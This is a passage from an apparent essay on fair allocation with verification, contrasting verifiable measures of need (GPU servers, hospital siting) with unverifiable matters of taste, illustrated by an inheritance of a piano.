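Greco and Scarcello assume that a publicly known formula determines a good's value from measurable properties of the good and the agent. This assumption suits many claims about need. In the earlier example of GPU servers, the manager could look for the slower machine that a team claims not to have and time the job on it.

Someone still has to choose the formula. Even when the number of patients in each town is known, deciding how many short journeys to hospital should count as much as one long one takes judgment. In the model of Ben-Porath and colleagues, the checks reveal how much the allocator would benefit from choosing each town, and how strongly each town wants the hospital does not matter.

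There is no such formula for taste. An executor can check whether Ana plays the piano, has room for it or already owns another. This might expose an implausible claim, but it can't establish whether the piano is worth 60 of her 100 points or 50. Watching her use it afterwards wouldn't settle that either, since she might play it every day and still have preferred the painting and the clock.
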